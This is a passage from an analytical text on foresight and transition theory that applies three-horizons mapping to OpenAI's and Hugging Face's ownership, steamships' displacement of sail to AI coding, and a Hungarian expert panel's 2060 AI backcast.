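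Practitioners have thought more about power than about anything else the method leaves out. Hodgson and Midgley, in *Bringing Foresight into Systems Thinking*, point out that power affects how people agree on what the system is and whose interests an improvement should serve. Sharpe and colleagues add that large companies can buy up or suppress innovations that threaten them and influence the rules that govern them. They think a good session brings this out. In the transport study, participants worked out that one citizen could do little about the supply of electric cars except buy one or join a campaign. An entrepreneur could raise money but do little to provide charging points, and a minister could change policy but might need industry's support.

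These findings are useful and come close to identifying decision points. But participants reached them by talking, and a group that spent its half hour filling in the map could easily miss them. The map's first-horizon line slopes downward at the same angle whether the people who depend on that horizon are a few struggling shopkeepers or the country's largest employers.

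## OpenAI's change of structure: how innovations are captured

People who fill in a three-horizons map have to decide whether each innovation will help replace the established system (H2-plus) or prolong it (H2-minus). The curves don't show what causes capture, but people can look for the causes. An innovator needs money, customers, staff or legal permission. Most people who can provide these work within the established system and offer them on terms that suit it. Innovators who accept them come to depend on that system and have a reason to keep it going.

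Suppose residents of the town that wants to give up gas by 2045 form a co-operative to build a shared heat network. In 2030 the gas company offers to lend them the £2 million they need if the network keeps gas boilers as a backup for twenty years. The residents accept, and the network heats their homes, but they now need a gas supply until 2050, five years after the town's target. Nobody has acted in bad faith, and without the loan there might be no network.

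Zapnito's *Three Horizons Thinking*, a guide for people planning digital projects, warns that established systems capture many innovations and that only a few lead to a radically different future. It suggests that innovators decide in advance how they will assess offers of finance. In an essay on the method, Sharpe writes that entrepreneurs find it "much easier to serve the old systems" than to replace them.

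An innovation can fail without being captured. Meat substitutes stayed in a niche when the Dutch Agriculture Ministry left them to the market, but most of them did nothing to prolong the meat industry.

### Why the label needs a third horizon

Sharpe and colleagues define H2-plus innovations as ones that help extend the first horizon and also help the third emerge. An innovation that prolongs the established system is therefore H2-minus only if it also fails to lead to the third horizon, and nobody can judge this without first saying which third horizon they mean.

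Squishy Computer, a technology newsletter, classes rooftop solar as H2-plus and carbon capture fitted to gas power stations as H2-minus. A large solar farm owned by an existing electricity company is harder to place because its classification depends on the third horizon. The farm is H2-plus if that horizon is electricity without carbon emissions, but probably H2-minus if it is a country where households produce their own power and large energy companies lose their dominance.

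Sharpe and colleagues accept that the label is "not absolute" and add that an H2-minus innovation may still be worth having. For example, the more efficient vehicles in the British transport study would have relieved some problems in the short term.

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*, the founders, who included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, together pledged $1 billion. The established system at the time was AI research inside large technology companies, which had far more money and computers than OpenAI and answered to shareholders.

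In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was almost a decision point, since it named an actor and a condition. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI, and it set out no procedure for others to challenge its judgement.

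By 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, needed more money than it could raise in donations. The non-profit set up a company that could take investment, kept control of the company, and capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who paid $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit's mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing.

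### Five days in 2023

In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal power to do this and no shareholders to answer to. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

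The board had kept its legal control while OpenAI came to depend on people who could take their work elsewhere. Without its staff and Microsoft's computers, the non-profit would have controlled very little. A board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may therefore be unable to make the dismissal last. This doesn't show that the board was right about Altman. Many employees held equity, but they may also have opposed the decision because they trusted him or thought the directors had explained themselves badly.

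### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's leaders next planned to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. They dropped the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). Investors, however, were pressing OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, which led a large funding round that year, disclosed that its investment could fall from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of December.

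The company became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's summary, *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, explains that the Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, checked that profit would not dilute the safety mission and that the non-profit would keep control and be treated fairly in the deal. She announced in October 2025 that she had no objection.

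The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%. Because the foundation owns a minority of the shares, its control depends on its right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The deal also ended the cap on investors' returns. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors had put in $10 billion under the 100-times cap, so they could take out $1 trillion before the non-profit received anything. If the company pays out $1 trillion in total, the non-profit gets nothing under the cap but $260 billion from a 26% stake. If it pays out $5 trillion, the non-profit gets $4 trillion under the cap but $1.3 trillion from the stake. The non-profit gets the same amount under either arrangement if the total payout is about $1.35 trillion.

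The real terms were more complicated, and the foundation also holds rights to further shares. Still, the exchange probably leaves the non-profit richer if OpenAI becomes a very successful but otherwise ordinary company, and poorer if AGI creates wealth on a scale never seen before, which is the possibility the cap was mainly designed for.

### Late 2026

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and in June it filed confidentially to go public, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). Amazon committed $50 billion to the March round, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia also sell the cloud computing and chips that AI companies need. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman put the listing on hold in September, saying that safety and alignment (making AI systems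 act as people intend) should come first.

The company still needs a great deal of outside money. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), relaying a report based on unnamed sources, puts its net spending at $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year. Spending at this year's rate would use up the founders' original pledge in about eight days.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity at the end of 2025, plus rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion. It had given about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, but it had owned the new stake for only two months. It has since approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*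 (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

### What a map drawn in 2015 could have flagged

A group discussing OpenAI at its founding could have asked what the laboratory would need and who could provide it, even though the group could not have predicted ChatGPT or a $122 billion funding round.

| Year | Who decided | Decision | What a 2015 map could have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The founders | Start a non-profit funded by pledges | Computing might cost more than donors will give |
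| 2018 | OpenAI's leaders | Promise to assist a safer rival | The laboratory might have reasons to keep racing |
| 2019 | The non-profit's board | Accept investors, with a cap on returns | Investors might ask for better terms each time |
| 2023 | The board, then staff and Microsoft | Dismiss Altman, then bring him back | Staff can leave for richer employers |
| 2025 | OpenAI's leaders and two attorneys general | End the cap but keep non-profit control | State officials can set terms for a charity |
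| 2026 | Altman | Postpone the share listing | Public shareholders would add another claim on the company |

Filling in most of the last column requires only ordinary knowledge of how companies and charities work. A map would have been less useful for deciding how to respond. The founders could have kept OpenAI small and concentrated on safety research, or sought government money, which would have come with its own conditions.

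They could also have written a rule in 2015 requiring the consent of named outsiders before anyone changed the structure. This would have been easy at the time and seems to be the main missing step. Jennings and her Californian colleague played a similar role ten years later because the law gave them a say over a charity's assets. Legal permission can be one cause of capture, but here the officials who could grant it used their terms to resist pressure from investors.

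### The case that capital markets captured OpenAI

At each stage OpenAI removed or loosened a restriction that stood in the way of raising money. It first took donations, then offered investors capped returns, and later uncapped ones. Its leaders would also have ended the non-profit's oversight if state officials had not stepped in. The board used its strongest power in 2023 when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

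OpenAI has also adopted a business model from the established system. It introduced advertising in ChatGPT, and Eadicicco and Duffy relay a report that it expects advertising to be its biggest source of revenue by 2030. Outlook Business gives projections for that year of $100 billion from advertising, out of more than $280 billion in total revenue. People who hoped in 2015 that OpenAI would be an alternative to the large technology companies would now find that it has become another one, competing with the rest for customers and capital.

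On this reading, the charter's promise has become almost impossible to keep. To stop competing, OpenAI would have to tell investors who had just committed $122 billion that it was going to help a rival. If the announcement reduced OpenAI's value by only 10%, the foundation's stake would fall by about $14 billion, more than 300 times what the foundation gave away in 2025.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, compared the foundation to a corporate foundation that serves the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes him as calling the foundation's control "illusory", since he saw no sign that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. He overstates this, because the board tried to do so in 2023, but the way that attempt ended is stronger evidence for his conclusion than the argument he gave.

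### The case that OpenAI adapted to keep its mission

The other reading is that advanced AI costs so much to build that OpenAI, had it relied on donations, would probably have become a small, well-meaning laboratory with little influence, while companies with no such mission built the most capable systems. A promise to assist a safer rival is also worth more from an organisation that has staff and computers to offer.

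OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the 2025 deal as a way for the company's mission and commercial success to "advance together". The foundation and the company have the same mission, and the foundation can replace the company's directors. The foundation's money is going to disease research and to reducing the harms of AI, among other causes.

Investors made some concessions. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, as Fortune (2025) reports, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods will also end in 2030, or earlier if AGI arrives and is verified.

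Supporters of this reading can also point to things OpenAI has turned down. Altman put off the listing, and the company paused some of its training in 2026 over safety. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that Altman holds no equity, though he now says he should have taken some, and Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier this year.

### Weighing the two readings

The capture reading better explains how OpenAI's structure changed, because money accounts for the timing and direction of the 2019 and 2025 changes better than any change of mind about how to benefit humanity.

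Whether the changes defeated OpenAI's mission depends on how the third horizon is defined, and "benefits all of humanity" is too vague to serve as one. OpenAI may still be H2-plus if the third horizon is AGI built by an organisation that a charity controls, but it is clearly H2-minus if the third horizon is AI development without a race for investors' money. Critics who say that OpenAI betrayed its mission and defenders who say that it kept it may therefore agree on every event since 2015 but disagree about what the mission means.

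The adaptation reading also depends on the claim that the foundation controls the company, which has had no public test since 2023. Since then, the foundation has not visibly forced the company to do anything its managers and investors opposed. Altman's decision on the listing shows that the managers can refuse something, but it is little evidence of what the foundation can do.

The courts have not resolved this either. Musk's lawsuit over the change to a for-profit structure failed because he brought it too late, and his lawyer said he would appeal.

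### Open-weight models and Hugging Face

The labels are harder to apply when people want different things. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Someone who wants many countries and companies to build AI without permission from a few large firms may see this as H2-plus. Someone who wants the world to depend less on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing might call it H2-minus if most users still run the models on those suppliers' machines.

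A third person may want governments to be able to stop the use of dangerous AI. Open-weight models make this harder because nobody can recall a copy after thousands of people have downloaded it. "Captured" is the wrong word for this problem, because the models might well replace the established system and lead to a future this person fears. An innovation is H2-plus if it helps to reach one chosen future and H2-minus if it prolongs the present, so neither label fits an innovation that leads to a different future.

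In a more familiar kind of case, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share millions of open models and datasets. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the deal should close in the first half of 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*, investors in Hugging Face will get about $11.9 billion, and employees who join Nvidia and stay will share up to about $1 billion in equity.

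Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive when it announced the deal, pledged that the platform would stay open to other companies' models, clouds and chips. If Nvidia keeps this pledge, it could use its wealth to make the platform more reliable and help open models spread. It could also steer developers towards its own chips without banning anyone else's, for example by making its own tools work slightly better.

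NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that US Justice Department officials want to know whether owning Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture" one of the main channels through which developers get AI models. Their question is about competition, so it is narrower than the one a three-horizons group would ask and easier to answer with evidence. Some evidence may already exist from Nvidia's purchase in December 2025 of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep access open, and researchers could check whether users of rival chips have received updates and support as quickly since then.

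### Signs fixed in advance

Anyone can call an innovation captured after it has disappointed them. To limit this, people could agree on observable signs of capture before they know the outcome. Three questions would cover much of what went wrong, or may have gone wrong, in these cases.

| Question | Sign of capture | OpenAI in late 2026 | Hugging Face after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can veto? | Nobody without a financial stake can block a major decision | The foundation can replace directors, but nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI | Nvidia will have the final say, subject to the law |
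| Who is paid? | Those who decide gain mainly from the established system's growth | Altman has no equity, but Brockman and the foundation have very large stakes | Staff will hold Nvidia equity |
| What can be refused? | The organisation could not survive a year after refusing its main funder or supplier | Doubtful, with $45 billion of net spending a year | Depends on how Nvidia treats rival chips |

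Each sign needs a date, a threshold and someone to judge it. People who disagree about OpenAI's structure could name a judge now and set December 2028 as the date. They could ask whether the foundation has blocked or changed a major decision against the wishes of the company's managers, and whether it has moved at least a fifth of its wealth out of OpenAI. They could also ask whether OpenAI has named an outsider to decide when its promise to assist a rival applies.

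The veto is the hardest to judge, because managers may not propose a plan they expect the foundation to reject. A record with no vetoes could therefore mean that the foundation has no power or that it has a lot. Minutes would help to tell which is true if they showed which plans managers withdrew or rewrote after the foundation objected. It would also help to know how many of the foundation's directors have no seat on the company's board.

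The choice of signs still depends on which third horizon someone wants. Someone who only wants cheap, capable AI has little reason to care who holds a veto at OpenAI. But people who do care could agree on the signs for Hugging Face before the sale is complete, while neither side knows whether Nvidia will keep its promise.

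## Steamships and AI coding: the multi-level perspective on displacement

Steam engines were first used in shipping to help sailing ships. Steam tugs pulled large sailing ships in and out of port, and some owners added engines to their sailing ships for days without wind. Someone drawing a three-horizons map in 1820 could reasonably have called this capture, because steam made the established system work better. But by 1883, steamships made up 51% of Britain's registered tonnage.

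In *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes*, Geels (2001) used this history to develop the multi-level perspective, the theory of niches, regimes and landscapes. His 2002 journal version covers the same case. In his account, shipping was already changing before steam mattered much, and steamships spread when they suited changes that other people had started. He wanted to avoid the usual story of a heroic newcomer beating an old rival.

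### Protected beginnings, 1807 to the 1840s

The first steamboats made money where sails worked badly. Robert Fulton's *Clermont* began carrying passengers on the Hudson River in 1807, at about 5 miles an hour. The Hudson had poor winds, no towpaths for horses, bad roads nearby and plenty of cheap firewood. At sea, a steamship needed so much coal that it had little room left for cargo. The *Savannah* crossed the Atlantic in 1819 with an engine as well as sails, but until about 1835 people thought regular ocean steamships impossible.

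The British government created a larger niche in 1838, when it began paying steamship companies to carry mail. Steamships were expensive, but they didn't have to wait for the wind. Letters from London to Bombay had taken an average of 108 days by sailing ship. By 1840 they took 39 days by train, steamship and an overland stretch through Egypt. Merchants used the faster mail to direct their sailing ships, so steamships still supported the old sailing regime.

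The subsidies gave builders time to solve a series of problems, each of which led to another. Paddle wheels came out of the water in high waves, so builders tried screw propellers. The screws shook wooden hulls apart, so builders turned to iron. Iron hulls disturbed the compass, and nobody had a proper remedy until 1855. Some early iron ships capsized at launch, and one company kept a fleet upright with brick walls along the bottom of the hulls. Builders did not combine iron hulls, screws and compound engines, which use the same steam twice, into a settled design until the late 1850s and early 1860s.

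### How the regime tipped

Events unrelated to ship design created a mass market. The Irish potato famine and the European revolutions of 1848 drove people abroad, and the California gold rush attracted them. More than two million Europeans left for America between 1846 and 1855. In 1850 the steamer *City of Glasgow* made a considerable profit by carrying 400 passengers, and steamship companies became interested in poor emigrants. Steamers carried 45% of European emigrants by 1863 and 81% by 1866.

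Steamships took longer to displace sailing ships in freight. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, shortened the route to Asia, but its winds were too weak and variable for sailing ships.

| Year | Steamships' share of British registered tonnage |
|---|---|
| 1850 | 4.7% |
| 1860 | 9.7% |
| 1869 | 16.6% |
| 1874 | 31.3% |
| 1883 | 51% |

The canal was probably not the only cause of the jump after 1869. Geels points out that it affected only a few routes. Engines were also improving. As steamships burned less coal, the distance over which they could compete grew from about 3,000 miles in 1870 to 5,000 miles in 1875. A single history can't show how much of the growth came from the canal and how much from the engines.

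Owners of sailing ships responded to steamships by building longer ships with iron hulls, adding masts, and installing machinery that let them sail with about 30% of the usual crew. They also moved into cargoes such as coal, wool and guano, where low cost mattered more than speed. This kept sail dominant for more than a decade after 1870. Historians call such late improvement of an old technology the "sailing ship effect".

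Ports and fuel supplies also had to change. British ports spent about £159 million on their facilities between 1850 and 1914, and companies set up coaling stations around the world. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, came before these changes. It was six times larger than other ships of its time and never made money because there were not enough passengers, cargo or docks for it.

Geels draws three general mechanisms from the case. A new technology moves through a succession of niches, as steam did from rivers to mail, passengers and freight. It often begins as an add-on to the old technology, then forms a hybrid with it. And it spreads beyond its niches by growing with an expanding market, so it doesn't have to take every customer from the incumbents.

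### Four transition pathways

In *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, Geels and Schot (2007) sort such histories into four types. Their "transition pathway" is a pattern historians can recognise across several cases, whereas a pathway in backcasting is a set of steps someone intends to take.

Which type occurs depends on whether a niche alternative is ready when outside pressure hits the regime, and whether that alternative competes with the regime or can be added to it. Without outside pressure, Geels and Schot expect the regime to keep reproducing itself, even if radical alternatives exist.

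| Transition pathway | Conditions | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moderate pressure, no alternative ready | Incumbents change direction themselves | Dutch cities move from cesspools to sewers |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | Large, sudden pressure, no alternative ready | Incumbents lose faith, several novelties compete, and one wins | American horse-drawn transport gives way to trams and cars |
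| Technological substitution | Strong pressure, with a competing alternative ready | Newcomers displace incumbents | Steamships replace sailing ships |
| Reconfiguration | Incumbents adopt add-ons to solve local problems | The add-ons lead to changes in the regime's basic structure | American factories move to mass production |

Geels and Schot suggest four signs that an alternative is ready: its developers have settled on a dominant design, powerful organisations support it, its price and performance have improved and are expected to improve further, and it has more than 5% of the market. Steamships had 4.7% of British tonnage in 1850, just as the emigrant trade began to adopt them.

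The types are less distinct than they appear in the table. Geels and Schot class steamships as substitution, although Geels had earlier emphasised that steam began as an add-on, which is how reconfiguration begins. Geels and Schot acknowledge that their examples mix several types, and they expect slowly growing pressure to produce a sequence of types that starts with transformation and perhaps ends in substitution. *The enactment of socio-technical transition pathways* (Geels, Kern and colleagues, 2016) later reformulated the typology and compared electricity transitions in Germany and Britain.

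Factory electrification is a particularly useful comparison for AI. A nineteenth-century factory had one steam engine, which turned a long shaft that drove every machine through belts. Some owners first put an electric motor between the engine and the shaft, which left the factory much as it was. Engineers later gave each machine its own motor, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied 5% of the power in American industry in 1899 and 25% in 1909. Ford began experimenting with the new layout at its Highland Park factory in 1913 and built a plant designed around it in 1920.

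### How incumbents resist

The early theory included little about power. *Regime Resistance against Low-Carbon Transitions* (Geels, 2014) addresses this by describing four forms of resistance in British electricity. Instrumental resistance uses money, staff and access to officials. Discursive resistance means influencing how people talk about a problem, for example by presenting it as a matter of reliable electricity supply. Material resistance means improving the old technology, as the owners of sailing ships did. Institutional resistance relies on laws and habits of government that already favour incumbents.

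Geels concluded that the resilience of coal, gas and nuclear power was cancelling out the benefits of renewables, and that policymakers put too much hope in green innovation alone. But coal's resilience did not last, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station ten years later.

Wesche and Hendriks (2026), in *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions*, describe a similar struggle in Germany. A 1990 law made utilities buy renewable electricity at 90% of the retail price. In 1997 the utilities persuaded the government to propose lower payments, but parliament rejected the change after protests by environmentalists, farmers, metalworkers and church groups. The utilities kept building coal and gas plants, and in 2010 they produced only 6.5% of the country's renewable electricity. Renewables still grew from 3.6% of all electricity in 1990 to 44.6% in 2022, helped by the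 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, after which the government returned to phasing out nuclear power.

Pioneers can lose even when a transition succeeds. Many German makers of solar panels went bankrupt when cheaper Chinese panels arrived.

### AI in software development, 2021 to 2026

In software, the regime is the usual way organisations produce and maintain programs. A programmer writes a change and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared code. A colleague reads it, automatic tests run, and the company later releases a new version. The regime also includes job ladders, customer contracts and the expectation that someone can explain why the code does what it does.

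AI entered programming as an add-on. In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. By 2025 companies were selling coding agents, systems that take an instruction, edit many files, run the tests and submit the finished change.

The protected space was partly inside the AI companies, whose own engineers had reasons to tolerate poor early versions. Investors who covered these companies' losses played a role similar to the British mail subsidy. Schot and Geels's *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys* warns about niches of this kind. Many of the technology trials it reviews involved too narrow a group and tested only whether the technology worked. People were more likely to question their assumptions when trials included outsiders. An AI company's engineers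 can learn a lot about whether an agent writes good code, but probably less about how a hospital should check that code.

The landscape includes interest rates, competition between the United States and China, and the rush to invest in AI. These put some pressure on software companies to cut costs, but none has yet done to ordinary programming what the Suez Canal did to sailing ships on the route to India.

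The available figures measure quite different things:

- **Google.** Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.
- **Anthropic.** The developer of the Claude models reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.
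- **One firm with 802 developers.** Pull requests reached 2.09 times their baseline.
- **Coding and releases.** Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.
- **US firms.** The share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026.

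Google's and Anthropic's figures don't show which company relies on AI more, because both companies sell AI and reported their own figures, nineteen months apart. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of the work it does. If an agent writes 800 routine lines and an engineer spends a week on the 200 that matter, AI has written 80% of the code.

The contrast between activity and releases is more informative. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 13. If AI raises the number written to 28 and the reviewers get no faster, the team can release only 13, and 15 unread changes join the queue every week. Activity would then rise by 180% and releases by 30%, which is the gap reported. The gap could also arise because teams are putting more changes into each release or writing code that nobody needs.

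The Census figure covers AI in general, not only coding. At four percentage points every eight months, adoption would take more than four and a half years to rise from 22% to 50% of US firms. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, and firms that use AI may use it for everything or just to draft emails. Still, it would be a mistake to treat Anthropic as typical.

### Which transition pathway fits

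Reconfiguration fits best so far. Established companies adopted AI as an add-on, only to write code faster. At companies where it now writes most of the code, people are beginning to change how they divide up and check the work. Many other firms are probably still at the stage of the single electric motor, with the same teams, meetings and job titles as before.

De-alignment fits poorly, because incumbents have not lost faith in software development and are spending heavily on it. Substitution is possible later, and might mean that a shop asks an AI system for a stock-control program instead of buying one from a software company. Coding agents look ready by the four signs that Geels and Schot suggest, though their design may not have settled. Strong outside pressure seems to be missing.

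This makes AI coding a fair test of the theory. Geels and Schot expect a stable regime to survive unless it comes under such pressure. If AI systems replace most programmers by 2030 without a recession, a war or some other shock, the theory will be incomplete, perhaps because a technology can improve fast enough to displace a regime without outside pressure.

### Review, liability and training

Geels divides a regime into seven dimensions: technology, user practices and markets, symbolic meaning, infrastructure, industry structure, policy, and scientific knowledge. A planner can find at least three missing steps by going through these dimensions and asking what else has to change if AI writes most code.

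Code review can hold up AI coding as docks held up shipping, where faster ships were little use if they waited weeks to unload. In most companies, the head of engineering would have to decide which changes a person must read. A cautious start would be to release only low-risk changes unread for three months, then compare their faults with those in changes that people had checked.

Liability is harder to assign when no person wrote or read the code that lost a customer's data. The programmer's employer, the AI company and the customer could each end up paying. Shipping similarly lacked rules for a new technology when Lloyd's Register listed an iron steamer in 1837 but issued no rules for building iron ships until 1855. Insurers cut their premiums on screw-driven ships from 4% to 1.25% during the 1850s, as confidence in them grew. Premiums for software that nobody has reviewed could likewise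 show how much outsiders trust it, and would be better evidence than a developer's own figures.

Training has the clearest deadline. Junior programmers have usually learned by writing the simple code that AI now writes. If a company wants reviewers with ten years' experience in 2036, somebody has to hire them as beginners in 2026. Each company would prefer that another paid for the training, since trained programmers can leave. The deadline doesn't apply if people can learn to review without years of writing code, or if AI systems can do the reviewing, but a company that counts on either may be taking a risk without realizing it.

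The dimensions prompt a planner to look for missing steps, though an experienced manager might have listed the same three steps without them. They don't specify a date or who should act. The training deadline comes from backcasting from 2036, so the two methods are more useful together than alone.

### Where transformative AI strains the theory

Software is one regime. Transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) would raise problems that steamships did not.

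In the simplest version of substitution, new firms displace old ones, but AI developers are often incumbents too. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and Google is an incumbent in search as well as a leading developer of AI. The German utilities left renewables to others, while these companies are leading the change and can decide how far it threatens their existing products. They have more reason to resist limits on AI than to resist AI itself, and they could use all four forms of resistance against those limits. Opposition to AI itself may come from people with less money. Labourers, merchants and weighers were among those who fought over grain elevators when they arrived in the port of Rotterdam.

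AI also enters many regimes at once. Geels distinguishes the replacement of one technology in one area from changes across a whole economy. He treats electricity as a series of transitions in trams, lighting, factories and heating. A researcher could likewise study AI in software, law and medicine separately. But trams and factory motors were different machines, whereas a single AI model may serve programmers, lawyers and doctors, and an update can reach all of them on the same day. A serious failure in medicine might then lead to rules that also affect programming.

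Wesche and Hendriks list seven current research topics, including interaction between several systems, the decline of regimes and the reorientation of incumbents. AI is not on the list, and their examples of niche innovations come from transport, food and energy, where the theory has been used most.

The levels can also get mixed up. Geels and Schot define the landscape as conditions that people in the niche and regime cannot influence in the short run. A small software firm can treat AI progress and the price of computing as part of the landscape, but a large AI company influences both.

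The strangest problem is that AI systems might become actors. Geels wrote that technology "of itself, has no power, does nothing" without people and organisations. But suppose coding agents at 10,000 companies all tend to choose the same free software library, and it becomes the standard though nobody at those companies intended that. A planner can still trace the choice to the AI company that trained the agents and ask it to change them. That gets harder if AI systems also do most of the work of training their successors, and the theory would then need a new account of who makes the rules.

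### Regimes, landscapes and agency

The standard criticisms of the theory also affect its use for AI. Geels's *The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions* responds to seven of them, including that the theory neglects agency, is unclear about regimes, and treats the landscape as a catch-all category.

Berkhout and colleagues objected in 2004 that researchers can define a regime at several levels, so that a revolution at one level is a minor change at another. Geels and Schot reply that researchers should decide what they are studying before they apply the theory. Later work also distinguished the system, meaning tangible things such as machines and users, from the regime, meaning the rules people follow. This helps, but researchers can still choose the level after seeing the result. For example, if the regime is writing code by hand, AI has already displaced it at Anthropic,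 but if it is companies paying other companies for software, very little has changed.

Landscape pressure is similarly easy to identify in hindsight, because a historian can nearly always find a war, a price rise or a change in values that came before a transition. Geels and Schot partly address this by classifying outside changes by their frequency, size, speed and scope. This makes claims about pressure more precise, but analysts still have to make them before the outcome is known.

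Smith and colleagues objected in 2005 that the theory was "overly functionalistic" and left too little room for people's choices. Geels and Schot answer that people follow, use and rewrite the rules at every level, and that detailed case studies show this. They concede that such choices are not very visible in short summaries of changes lasting more than fifty years.

Their answer is good enough for historians, who can look up who did what, but it is less useful to a planner who needs to know whom to persuade next month. In a 2019 brief prepared with Geels, the International Science Council (ISC) says the theory's developers also accept the criticism that it covers inequality, poverty and working conditions less fully than the environment. An account of AI coding with that weakness could describe the new regime well but leave out what happened to the people who would have been its junior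 programmers.

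## A Hungarian panel's AI future for 2060: who chooses the end state

AI coding may leave junior programmers worse off because nobody planned for them. A backcast can overlook people even earlier, when someone chooses the end state.

In the summer of 2022, sixteen Hungarian specialists met for two one-day workshops to describe the AI they would like to see in 2060 and work back from it. Alexandra Köves, an ecological economist at Corvinus University of Budapest, carried out the study with Lilla Vicsek, Katalin Fehér and Máté Fischer. They published the results in 2024 under the name "entangled AI", a term they borrowed from quantum physics to express that AI, people, society and nature all affect one another. They searched the leading journals and found no earlier backcast about the desirable future of AI in general.

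### Two days on the year 2060

In *Artificial intelligence serving the future*, Köves, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) set out to learn what AI experts would like to see by 2060 and which steps the experts thought important. The panel included AI developers from the energy and car industries, a lawyer, several academics, a journalist, and the head of a non-profit that promotes open-source knowledge.

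On the first day, participants wrote short headlines from an ideal future, on themes the researchers had set, and developed them in small groups whose members kept changing. The researchers combined the results into one text, which the participants reviewed and revised. On the second day, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas and defined steps towards them. The panel spent about six hours on the vision and four on the steps.

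The published dates for the steps are 2050, 2040 and 2025. Although 2030 would fit the ten-year pattern better than 2025, a step due in 2025 was close enough for participants to start work on it.

In the panel's vision, no central body owns AI, because the participants thought that a centralised system present in every part of life would make people dependent and society fragile. People live in self-organised communities that govern themselves by liquid democracy, in which each person can vote on an issue directly or lend their vote to someone they trust. Profit motivates a smaller share of what people do. AI helps meet everyone's basic needs, and society fairly shares the extra income that AI generates. Anyone may opt out of using AI.

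In the panel's future for 2060, AI is fully capable of developing itself, but human experts still oversee its direction. It has to stay within the planet's limits, like any other activity. To let people be "human beings rather than human doings", society rewards useful work that nobody pays for today.

### The researchers' map

After the workshops, the researchers spent about ten hours turning the panel's arguments into a systems map, a diagram whose arrows show how one thing influences another. They took the variables from the vision, the goals and the steps, and tried to draw only relationships that the participants had discussed.

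They then sorted the variables by counting arrows. Individual well-being had ten arrows pointing to it, more than any other variable, so they treated it as the aim of the system. Variables with at least three arrows pointing out were instruments, such as better AI services or less profit-seeking. Variables with arrows pointing out but none pointing in were preconditions. These included open knowledge about AI, human oversight, public participation and respect for the Earth's limits.

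By this definition, nothing else on the map brings a precondition about, so the map shows where the pathway lacks a cause. If open knowledge is to make AI more trustworthy and more widely shared, somebody has to persuade or force companies to open up their knowledge, but no arrow represents that. The researchers compare the preconditions to the participants' credos, which people can hold without a plan for achieving them.

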